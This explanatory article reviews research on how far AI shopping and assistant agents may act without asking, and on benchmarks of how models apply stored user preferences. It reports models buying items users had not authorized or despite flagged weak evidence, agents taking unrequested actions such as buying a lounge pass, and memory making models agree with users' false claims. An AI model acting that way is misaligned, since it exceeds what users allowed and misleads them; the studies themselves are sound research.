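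Shimizu and colleagues describe an agent that knows a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. The shoe suits her taste, but that doesn't authorize the agent to pay for it. She might also care whether the product information is good enough, whether she can return the shoe, how the price compares with what she usually pays, and whether the purchase is urgent. The paper cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

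How far an agent may go without asking first therefore depends partly on the user's personal tolerance for unrequested actions, risks and side effects.

### What the participants judged

The researchers wrote 270 cases based on 15 profiles, ten for fashion and five for hotel booking. The fashion profiles come from real Amazon shoppers who repeatedly mention one concern in their reviews, such as fit. The hotel profiles use concerns from Booking.com reviews, such as wanting a quiet room. Each profile has 18 cases. In the most favourable case, the item suits the shopper's taste, the product information settles the concern, the shopper can return the item, the price is normal and nothing is urgent. In the others, one or more of these conditions is worse or the price is different.

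Fifteen people read the cases as if they were the shopper. For each case, they chose the most the agent could do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One person labelled all 270 cases and the other 14 labelled 60 each, for 1,110 labels in total. The participants came from the researchers' own circles, and two participants co-wrote the paper. Nobody spent any money, so the labels show what people think they would allow, which may differ from what they would allow when spending their own money.

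Even in the most favourable version, participants withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels, and in nearly all of those they wanted the agent to confirm first. They allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50% of labels) than for fashion (25%).

Two people who judged the same case gave the same answer only about half the time. Agreement was highest, at 71%, when the only problem was that the shopper couldn't return the item, because nearly everyone wanted to confirm such purchases. It was 39% for cases that varied the price and 34% for items that didn't suit the shopper's taste.

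### One rule for everyone

Shimizu and colleagues gave the cases to 16 language models, which often bought too readily. When a case stated that the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time. They also bought items when the evidence was missing or conflicting, and in 60% of those purchases the model's own output had flagged the problem. They followed stated spending limits much more reliably, buying in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% over the limit. Users who can express a constraint as a number should probably do so.

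The paper's population rule, C3-P, addresses weak evidence and is the same for every shopper. Before a purchase goes through, a second, cheaper model checks whether the product information resolves the shopper's main concern. If it doesn't, the software prompts the shopper to confirm.

The researchers tested the rule with five instructions that gave the agent increasing freedom. Under the most permissive instruction, "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself", the models went ahead with the purchase in 36% of the cases with weak evidence. With the rule, they never did. The rule produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agent had asked before every purchase. The most cautious instruction, to ask if there was any doubt, also prevented these purchases, but made the models hold back in 67% of the most favourable cases.

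These results are probably better than they would be in a real shop, because the researchers wrote the product information so that it clearly did or didn't settle the concern. Real product pages are less clear.

The rule also allows purchases in the most favourable cases, where permission was withheld in most labels. Checking the evidence better can't fix this, because the evidence in those cases is fine and some people still want the agent to ask them before it spends their money.

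### A limit for each person

Shimizu and colleagues learned individual limits by fitting a small statistical model, which they call a gate, to each participant's labels. The gate predicts the person's answer from five features of the case: evidence, returns, price, urgency and fit with the shopper's taste. It can learn, for example, that one person wants to confirm every final sale while another worries only about price.

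A gate trained on a person's own labels correctly predicted a median of about 72% of that person's remaining answers, with a range of 55% to 93%. The same kind of gate trained on the other participants' labels correctly predicted 30% to 68%. On the simpler question of whether the agent may buy automatically, the personal gate reached a median of 79% with 30 to 40 labels.

That is a lot of labels to request from a new user. An agent could collect them gradually from ordinary confirmations, but someone who books two hotels a year would wait a long time for a useful gate.

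A product could instead let each user choose a model and a permissiveness setting. The researchers tested whether any of the 80 combinations of 16 models and five instructions matched each participant. The table shows the results for the yes-or-no question, averaged over the 15 participants.

| How the agent decides | Share of its automatic purchases that the person allowed | Share of allowed purchases that it made | All decisions correct |
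|---|---|---|---|
| The person's most common answer every time | 4% | 7% | 68% |
| A rule learned from other people | 59% | 48% | 71% |
| The best single combination for everyone | 56% | 69% | 72% |
| The best combination for each person | 48% | 59% | 72% |
| Personal gate | 63% | 60% | 82% |
| Personal gate, adjusted for fashion or hotels | 65% | 77% | 78% |

Choosing a combination for each person worked no better than giving everyone the same one. With so few labels, the combination that best fits a person's past answers may fit them by luck. A permissiveness setting is also the wrong kind of control, because it changes how often the agent buys but can't make the agent strict about returns and relaxed about price.

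The personal gates did better, but the last column overstates how well every method did, because always giving the person's most common answer is right 68% of the time. The first column matters more to someone whose money is at stake. Even with the adjusted gate, the person had wanted to confirm or refuse about a third of the automatic purchases.

A limit learned for clothes was also almost no help in predicting answers about hotels. A gate trained on one domain and tested on the other predicted 31–32% of the three-way answers correctly, about the same as random guessing, compared with 83–91% when trained and tested on the same domain. This test used only one participant, an author who had labelled all the cases, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Until someone repeats it with more people, an agent should assume that a learned purchase limit applies only to the kind of purchase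 it came from.

Models don't always follow a personal limit, even when they are given one. The researchers turned each gate into a short list of written rules, such as confirming first when the shopper can't return an item, and gave the list to the models. Without the list, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person had not allowed it. With the list, they did so in 11% to 48%. They also became too cautious, missing 36% of the purchases they were allowed to make, up from 15%. The researchers derived the rules from the same cases they tested on, so new cases would probably be harder.

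### How much three objections should count

An agent can start with a population default and adjust it towards the user's personal limit as it learns more about them. The difficulty is deciding how fast to adjust it, and an invented example shows why the speed matters.

Suppose users object to 20% of a certain kind of automatic purchase, and an unwanted purchase is as much trouble as four questions. The agent should then ask when the chance of an objection exceeds 25%. It estimates a 20% chance for a new user, so it buys without asking.

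This user objects to the first three purchases. The new estimate depends on the weight *w* of the population default, which is the number of observations of this user that the default is worth:

estimated chance = (0.2*w* + objections) / (*w* + purchases).

| Weight of the default | Estimate after three objections | What the agent does next | Objections in a row before it starts asking |
|---|---|---|---|
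| 100 observations | 23/103, or 22% | Buys without asking | 7 |
| 10 observations | 5/13, or 38% | Asks | 1 |

The two agents have seen the same three objections but act in opposite ways. The estimate is exactly 25% when the default has a weight of 45, so an agent with a lighter default asks the user a question.

The right weight depends on how much people differ. If everyone objects to about 20% of these purchases, three objections in a row are mostly bad luck, and the agent should stay close to the default. If some users object to almost nothing and others to almost everything, three objections suggest that this user belongs to the second group. When users' rates follow a beta distribution, a common way to model such variation, the link is exact:

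standard deviation of users' rates = √(0.2 × 0.8 / (*w* + 1)).

A weight of 100 is right if users' rates typically differ from the average by about 4 percentage points, and a weight of 10 if they differ by about 12 points. A company with records from many users can estimate this spread, as long as it accounts for the chance variation in short records.

An agent should weight its defaults differently for different kinds of decisions. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, nearly everyone wanted to confirm final sales, so an agent should give heavy weight to a default of asking about them. People disagreed much more about price, so the agent should quickly learn each person's limit. However, the researchers never showed anyone the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from people who would answer differently on another day. If so, the agent learns less about a person from each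 answer and should give the default more weight.

The personal gates in the table work similarly. They start from a pattern learned from the other participants and move towards each person's own labels.

### What an agent can know about a stranger

A default's main advantage is that it works from the first purchase, before the agent has learned anything about the user. It also keeps one odd or mistaken reaction from changing the agent's behaviour. In the example, though, an agent with the lighter default starts asking after a single objection, even if the user clicked the wrong button.

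A single rule for everyone works badly for people whose needs are unusual. TidyBot had the same problem when it relied on common sense and put more than half of the objects in the wrong place. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of an agent that may send passport details only to recognized airlines. This rule obstructs a traveller who uses a small specialist booking service, and it is too permissive for a traveller who never wants an agent to share a passport.

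However, an agent can work out some limits without knowing the user, because almost anyone would want them in the same situation. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents find such limits by exploring a simulated iPhone in 205 scenarios. In one example, a user asks the agent to "Delete old documents to free up space" without mentioning that it should keep active projects and files that have no backup. The agent can't ask the user, but it can check the backup status before deleting anything.

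The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on scenarios about irreversible harm, at 50.0%. These models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Agents often failed because they acted without first checking things such as the user's calendar.

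An agent that made these checks would have less to learn about each user. In the laptop example, it could have noticed that no other copy of the beach photo existed and kept it, whether or not the user was especially attached to holiday pictures.

### When personal limits help

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested personal limits on a larger group. They asked 307 people to describe in their own words how they felt about sharing personal information. The same people then made 14,682 decisions about whether phone apps could use their location, contacts, camera and so on. Language models decided the same cases with and without each person's statement.

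On average, the statements raised agreement with the person's decisions only slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for Mistral Medium 3. But the change for individual users ranged from a drop of 33.33 percentage points to a rise of 54.55.

The researchers read the statements of the ten users who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had expressed strong views and acted on them, for example by saying that they grant apps every permission they request and then doing so. Many of those who lost had acted against what they said. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little information about their preferences.

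Showing GPT-4o eight of a user's own decisions didn't help either; agreement fell by about one point. The personal gates succeeded, but they used several times as many labels. Their task was also easier, since five features described every purchase, whereas the phone decisions involved 14 apps and many different situations.

Matching the user more closely isn't always an improvement. Participants allowed 45% of the requests that the researchers had classified as unnecessary or unrelated to what the app was doing. When GPT-4o disagreed with a participant about whether to allow access and explained why, the participant switched to its decision 49% of the time. Some of these people had probably overlooked something, but others may just have found the explanation persuasive.

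Users could also set their own limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automatic reviewer passed on. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

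The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those asked to approve each action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the agent asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group asked about every action.

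Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved more. Writing rules may have made them feel protected. Yan also counted any action outside the task as overreach, even if the person wanted it, so some may have been glad to get the lounge pass. Still, the many "ask" rules suggest that people find it hard to state a purchase limit in advance, which is a reason to learn it from their decisions.

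### When users stop reading

An agent can learn from a user's decisions only if the user is paying attention, and usage data gives some reason to doubt that users are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

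These averages are a poor guide to any one person's tolerance. If new users approve everything in 20% of sessions, one user in five may always do so, or every user may do so in a fifth of their sessions. An agent should treat users very differently in those two cases. The figures also don't show that individuals became more trusting. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and more cautious people may have used the product less or stopped using it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

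More recent figures suggest that users give many approvals without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, but when the software replaced one with a clearly dangerous command in an experiment, only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, but the decline over a session is harder to explain that way.

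An agent that learns from such approvals will treat the user's carelessness as tolerance. In the purchase example, three objections bring the lighter-default agent's estimate to 5/13, so it asks before each purchase. If the user then approves seven purchases in a row, the estimate falls to 5/20, or 25%, and the agent goes back to buying without asking. The calculation is the same whether or not the user read the requests. One remedy is to give an approval less weight than an objection, because objecting takes some thought and approving often doesn't. Another is to require the user's explicit agreement to a looser limit, as with any other inferred permission.

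Anthropic has moved towards a stronger default for everyone. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automatic check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible and lets the rest proceed. In the experiment, this check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Users who have set a different default keep it. However, auto mode ignores any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run any code, because that would let the agent bypass the check.

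## RPEval and OP-Bench: stored preferences applied where they do not belong

In the purchase study, a limit learned from clothes shopping was almost no help with hotels. An agent that doesn't notice where a preference stops applying will use an accurate record for the wrong task. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell when a stored preference should affect an answer. The paper gives the example of an assistant that has noted a user's taste for music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks when the user asks for audio to fall asleep to.

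### Right topic, wrong preference

Many memory systems search for notes by similarity of meaning. They convert each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts about similar things, and retrieve the notes whose lists are closest to the request's. Because this similarity depends mostly on topic, the search can retrieve a preference that conflicts with the purpose of the request. For example, a request for sleep audio brings up a note about rhythmic music because both concern things to listen to.

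Feng and colleagues define three correct ways to treat a stored preference:

| Treatment | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The preference wouldn't improve the answer and might mislead | A liking for blue, when the user wants a reading list |
| Support | The preference could improve the answer, but general suggestions are welcome too | A liking for spicy food, when the user wants a restaurant |
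| Dominate | An answer that goes against the preference would be wrong | A vegetarian diet, when the user wants a restaurant |

The right treatment depends on the request as well as the preference. At bedtime, the assistant should ignore the user's liking for strong rhythms, but the same liking could shape a whole playlist for running. When Feng and colleagues chose among the three treatments using similarity scores alone, they were right 36% of the time, barely better than guessing.

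### People and models on RPEval

To build the benchmark, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 expand 20 handwritten everyday situations into 100 and write about 800 short requests. For each request, they picked a treatment and then had the model invent preferences to fit it. This produced many irrelevant preferences, which earlier benchmarks mostly lacked. Automatic filtering left 8,255 combinations.

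Two people then independently labelled about 1,000 of these, and both agreed with the intended treatment about 92% of the time. Anyone who disagreed saw the model's reasoning and could change their answer. This may have biased some borderline labels towards the model's answer, but only about 4% of the items entered the test set this way. The final set has 953 items.

In the main test, a prompt told the models to consider whether each preference applied, and the models then chose how to treat it. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

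| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Several preferences: each one | Several preferences: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 93 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 39 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 56 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 39 | 2 |

When a preference should have been ignored, people chose to ignore it 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38%. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%. The models' low scores in the last column mostly reflect errors compounding across preferences, not a separate weakness. Someone who judges each preference correctly 93% of the time will get four out of four about 75% of the time (0.93⁴), while a model that is right half the time will do so about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

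The errors can matter in practice. One user who liked challenging routes when travelling asked for a family-friendly weekend drive with a child. GPT-4.1 suggested three kilometres of unpaved gravel road and a hike on a wild section of the Great Wall.

### Do stronger models do worse?

Greater capability did not stop the four models Feng and colleagues tested from applying irrelevant preferences, but the results don't establish their stronger claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring them. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the worst at ignoring preferences in the test above but the best when the models wrote full answers, leaving out an irrelevant preference 38% of the time, compared with 2% to 8% for the others. The models also come from three developers and differ in much more than capability. The only comparison within one developer is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 did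 worse at choosing the treatment (12% against 28%) but slightly better in written answers (8% against 2%).

RPEval, published in January 2026, tested models released in 2024 and 2025. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tested eight newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two cases in each of its 1,227 test pairs have the same preference and request but different situations, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one case.

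When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. They got both answers right in 3.6% to 18.3%. A stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.9% to 26.8%. The models did better when choosing among four prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 got 66.4% of pairs right that way but 9.3% when writing its own answers, so it could often recognize a suitable reply that it would not have produced.

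Some of the failures are debatable. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. The benchmark counts this as wrong, but such a user might prefer to wait. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered both a personal and a general option, which can be a sensible response to uncertainty. Even if every excluded pair counted as a success, the best model would score only about 29%.

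### Working backwards from the request

The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose, RP-Reasoner, treats the user's wording as evidence of what the user wants:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory).

The last term is the prior, how likely the user is to want something given only what the assistant remembers. The middle term is the chance that this user would phrase the request this way if they wanted that thing. For the sleep request, the calculation might look like this, with invented numbers:

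| What the user might want | Prior | Chance of asking for "something to fall asleep to" | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm audio (ignore the preference) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 67% |
| Some calm, some rhythmic (support) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 22% |
| Strongly rhythmic tracks (dominate) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 11% |

Memory alone favours rhythmic tracks, but someone who wanted them would be unlikely to ask for them this way. If the user had said "Put some music on", the chances might be 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30, and the rhythmic tracks would have a probability of 67%. The same note therefore has a large effect on that request and almost none on the original one.

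RP-Reasoner has a language model rank the three treatments instead of calculating these probabilities. The model ranks them twice, once by how well each explains the wording and once by how plausible each is beforehand. RP-Reasoner then adds each treatment's two ranks, picks the lowest total and breaks ties at random. In the sleep example, calm audio ranks first for wording and third beforehand, rhythmic tracks rank third and first, and the mixture ranks second both times. All three total four, so RP-Reasoner would choose at random. The formula makes calm audio three times as likely as the next option because it accounts for how much better one explanation is than another, which ranks discard.

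The method still raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at ignoring irrelevant preferences from 28% to 70% and GPT-5's from 12% to 50%. When given several preferences at once, the four models got all of them right in 17% to 31% of cases. The method takes roughly twice as many model calls as ordinary step-by-step prompting.

Feng and colleagues also tested RP-Reasoner on cases that a commercial assistant had handled badly, and report that it resolved about 80% of them. The improvement is smaller than that figure suggests, because a standard prompt already treated every preference correctly in 48% of these cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner.

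### What happens when memory is added

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compares the same models with and without memory on 1,700 test items about 20 users. It tests for three failures. Irrelevance means bringing in personal details that the question doesn't call for, such as mentioning cooking when a user who often talks about it asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Sycophancy means going along with the user's false claims, agreeing that something happened when it didn't, or always taking the user's side in a dispute. Repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the model keeps using the same few memories.

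Adding memory lowered the models' scores by a relative 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 83.1 to 56.0 with a plain search over past conversations and to 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarizes what it stores.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. A model without memory can't mention cooking if it doesn't know about it, so it scores almost 100 on irrelevance without having to judge what is relevant. The increase in sycophancy is more worrying, because memory made the model more likely to agree with the user's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 for resisting false factual claims without memory, but between 37.8 and 44.4 with any of the four memory systems.

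Hu and colleagues trace the problem to both search and generation. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was related to the question, and the models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much weight per word as the question. Filtering or compressing the memories before the model saw them raised scores by up to 20%, but the methods that helped most also reduced performance on a separate memory test by up to 8.5%.

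These models were already old by late 2026, but *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents. Failures from sycophancy rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Irrelevant memories also affected the settings agents chose when calling tools. Users may never see these settings, so they may not be able to disregard an odd one as they could an odd sentence in an answer.

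People's own judgements suggest that this makes some answers worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, some written with their personal memories and some without. Under an ordinary prompt, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers selected questions where memory made a large difference, so the results don't describe typical use. Automatic judges favoured the answers with memories much more often than the participants did, so a developer's claim of better personalization is less trustworthy if only a model has checked it.

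### Messages to other people

An agent that writes for the user can also embarrass the user in front of someone else. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models ten invented user profiles, each with five preferences on matters such as tone, emojis and nicknames. For each user, the models wrote 39 kinds of formal message to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. In one loan application, a model addressed the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard", and a message to an insurance agent began, "It's Rambo here!"

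The table shows how often four large models applied preferences that didn't suit the message and preferences that did. The last two columns give the results when the prompt included an instruction to use only suitable preferences.

| Model | Unsuitable, default prompt | Suitable, default prompt | Unsuitable, selective prompt | Suitable, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
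| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Every model could list the user's preferences perfectly, so forgetting doesn't explain these results. The four models applied suitable preferences about equally often but differed by a factor of two on unsuitable ones. They therefore give only weak support to Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that models which follow preferences more readily also misapply them more. A model can evidently become more selective without ignoring its user, since the selective prompt removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors while lowering its score on suitable preferences by only four points.

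The stricter prompt in PairPref helped less, perhaps because the clues there are subtler. A model can easily see that jokes don't belong in a letter to a tax official, but it needs more inference to work out what a nearly empty wristband means for a coffee order.

### Preferences that should reach further

An agent can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, first released March 2026) tested whether models extend a preference to new situations where the same reason applies. In their example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Each of 100 invented users had ten preferences that appeared in past conversations and three more that a reader could infer from them.

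All seven models scored lower on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences raised all seven scores on the inferred preferences. Five models then scored higher than they had on the original preferences without the reminder, so their earlier low scores seem to have come from not checking for the connection rather than from being unable to make it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without the reminder.

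The answer key is debatable, because someone who cares how companies test lipstick may not care what is in floor cleaner. An agent should treat the inference from one preference to the other as a guess. It can offer the eco-friendly cleaner as one option among several, which is the "support" treatment.

### Both errors in one system

Matching by topic can produce both errors. Suppose a search scores the similarity between the sleep request and the note about rhythmic music at 0.6, and between a request for floor cleaner and the note about cosmetics at 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the search retrieves the music note, which the agent should ignore, and misses the cosmetics note, which it could use. No cutoff fixes this, because any value that excludes the music note also excludes the cosmetics note.

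*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes dividing the memory by subject, which has a similar limitation. This division should keep recipes out of an answer about HTTP, but the note about rhythm would probably be in the same section as the sleep request, and cosmetics might be in a different section from cleaning products.

Better search would not be enough either, because these errors arose after the information had reached the model. Guo and colleagues gave the models the whole conversation history, and PairPref supplied the relevant preference every time. Recording the reason for a preference should help with both kinds of error. If the agent has recorded that the user likes strong rhythms because they help with running, it has grounds to set that preference aside at bedtime. If it has recorded that the user avoids certain cosmetics because of animal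 testing, it can look for a floor cleaner that wasn't tested on animals.

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in the same answers, with memories that included facts and past experience as well as preferences. It split each supplied memory into single statements and checked whether each had too much or too little influence on the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the nine models, gave at least one statement too much influence in 53.3% of answers and at least one too little in 35.8%. Only 28.4% of answers had neither error, so about 18% must have had both.

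Training against one error often made the other worse. Cao and colleagues reduced both with a method that rewards or penalizes the particular words each statement affected. After training on the same kind of task, the small model Qwen3-8B gave fully correct answers 68% of the time, up from 15%.

### Prohibitions and tastes

RPEval and PairPref count an answer as wrong whether it uses a preference too much or too little. This is reasonable for tastes, because a user who gets the wrong music can ask for something else. But for prohibitions, such as the laptop owner's rule about deleting photos, applying the rule too narrowly can do far more harm than applying it too broadly.

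A system tuned to do well on these benchmarks could therefore become worse at following prohibitions. In RPEval's test set, "ignore" is the right treatment for 691 of the 953 items, which rewards systems that readily set preferences aside. RP-Reasoner made GPT-4.1 much better at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the share of preferences that GPT-4.1 correctly recognized as having to dominate fell from 96% to 90%. It still respected all of them in its written answers, so the loss may not affect what users see. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) calls the gap between remembering and using information a critical safety concern for health and medical facts, where one missed allergy could do more harm than many irrelevant suggestions.

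The formula behind RP-Reasoner is also incomplete for prohibitions, because it estimates what the user wants but not how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the laptop's owner writes, "Clear out everything you can, I'm desperate for space." The agent might estimate a 90% chance that this includes old photos. That would be enough if the stored preference were only a taste, but losing a wanted photo would hurt this user so much that a 10% chance of error is far too high, and the agent should ask. In Schauer's terms, an agent can treat a taste as a rule of thumb but should treat a prohibition as mandatory until the user makes an exception.

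An agent therefore needs to record whether an entry is a taste or a prohibition, and what it restricts. "I'm vegetarian" describes what one person eats, so an agent ordering lunch for that person's colleagues can include chicken. "Never buy meat with my card" restricts the purchase, so it applies no matter who is eating. The agent should check prohibitions against the action it is about to take, because a request like "Organize lunch for the team" can lead to a prohibited purchase without mentioning meat or the card.

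Extending a prohibition also carries different risks from extending a taste. If a user forbids posting pictures of their children online, the same reason probably covers sending strangers a link to the photo folder. An agent that is slow to make this connection, like the models in the study by Guo and colleagues, would send the link. It can guard against this by asking before any action that the reason for a prohibition might cover, even if the wording doesn't. If the prohibition turns out not to apply, the user has only had to answer an unnecessary question, whereas an agent that extends a taste too far and acts on it may leave the user with a lot of unwanted floor cleaner.

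## HorizonBench: preferences that change without being restated

An agent can apply a preference to the right tasks and still be wrong because the user no longer holds it. Preference drift is change over time in what a user wants, whether or not the user announces it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people's everyday preferences change, then tested whether language models can infer a change when the user mentions only the event that caused it.

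### How often preferences change

For the measurement, 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they like spicy food or crowded places, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do within two weeks and picked six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again.

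Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition. The share rises to 45.7% with a two-point cutoff and falls to 6.6% with a four-point cutoff.

Even 17.5% adds up. If events were independent, the chance of at least one such change after four events would be

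1 − 0.825⁴ ≈ 54%.

An agent that never revises its notes would therefore soon be wrong about something. But the participants chose the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, so the figure is too high for preferences in general. Even in the events that counted, an average of only 2.6 of the six ratings changed, which gives any one of them about an 8% chance of changing (0.175 × 2.6/6).

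Ratings also vary from one survey to the next, so the 17.5% includes changes that would have happened without the event. The sample was unusual too, with all but one of the participants reported to be under 40 and 87% working in data annotation or AI training. Older people with more settled habits may change less.

### Becoming a chief executive

HorizonBench uses 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. Software first sets what each user prefers and when a life event changes it, and a language model then writes conversations to match. The researchers therefore know what the user wants at any moment, which they could not know from real conversations. In line with the survey, they gave each life event a 15% chance of changing preferences.

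In one example, a user likes the assistant to discuss philosophical questions Socratically, mostly answering with further questions. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks that she can use. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that replies with more questions has correctly remembered a stated preference that is now out of date.

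HorizonBench has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about preferences that have changed. Each question offers five replies, which suit different versions of the preference. When a preference has changed, one reply fits the old version, so a model that picks it has probably failed to update.

People who get promoted don't have to give up Socratic discussion, and some would enjoy it more as a break from work. Li and colleagues tested how predictable the changes were by showing three people the old preference, the conversation about the event and five possible new preferences. The majority picked the intended preference on 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three did on 70%. Most of the changes are plausible, but a fair number are debatable.

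Many of the changes also leave evidence beyond a single event. Later conversations can reflect the new preference, and in about two thirds of the histories the new preference comes up more often than the old one.

### How 25 models did

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing.

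Scores below chance come from the way Li and colleagues selected the questions. They tested each candidate question on five models without the conversation history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording of the replies or from what most people like, and left 9.4% of the candidates. In the remaining questions, the correct reply is one that models are unlikely to choose without the history, so a model that can't use the history makes the same wrong guesses and scores below chance. When the researchers kept questions that only three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

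Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would fit the old preference. All 25 models exceeded that, averaging 29.2%. The excess is small and comes almost entirely from the questions that OpenAI's o3 wrote, where the average was 38.2%. The average was 25.7% for the questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash, which make up more than half of the total.

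All 25 models also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average (25.1% against 27.9%). They did almost as badly when nothing had changed, so drift is not their only problem.

### Forgetting and failing to update

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about drift itself. A model might choose the outdated reply because it can't find the relevant conversations in six months of text, or because it finds them but doesn't infer that the preference has changed. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by testing two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences.

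| What the model had to go on | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything except the evidence didn't help, which suggests the models had not been losing track of it. Adding a single sentence in which the user states the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that avoided the key words helped about as much, so the models were not just matching words. They had failed to infer the new preference from the event. The notes made results worse, even though the models were told to record any preference that changed.

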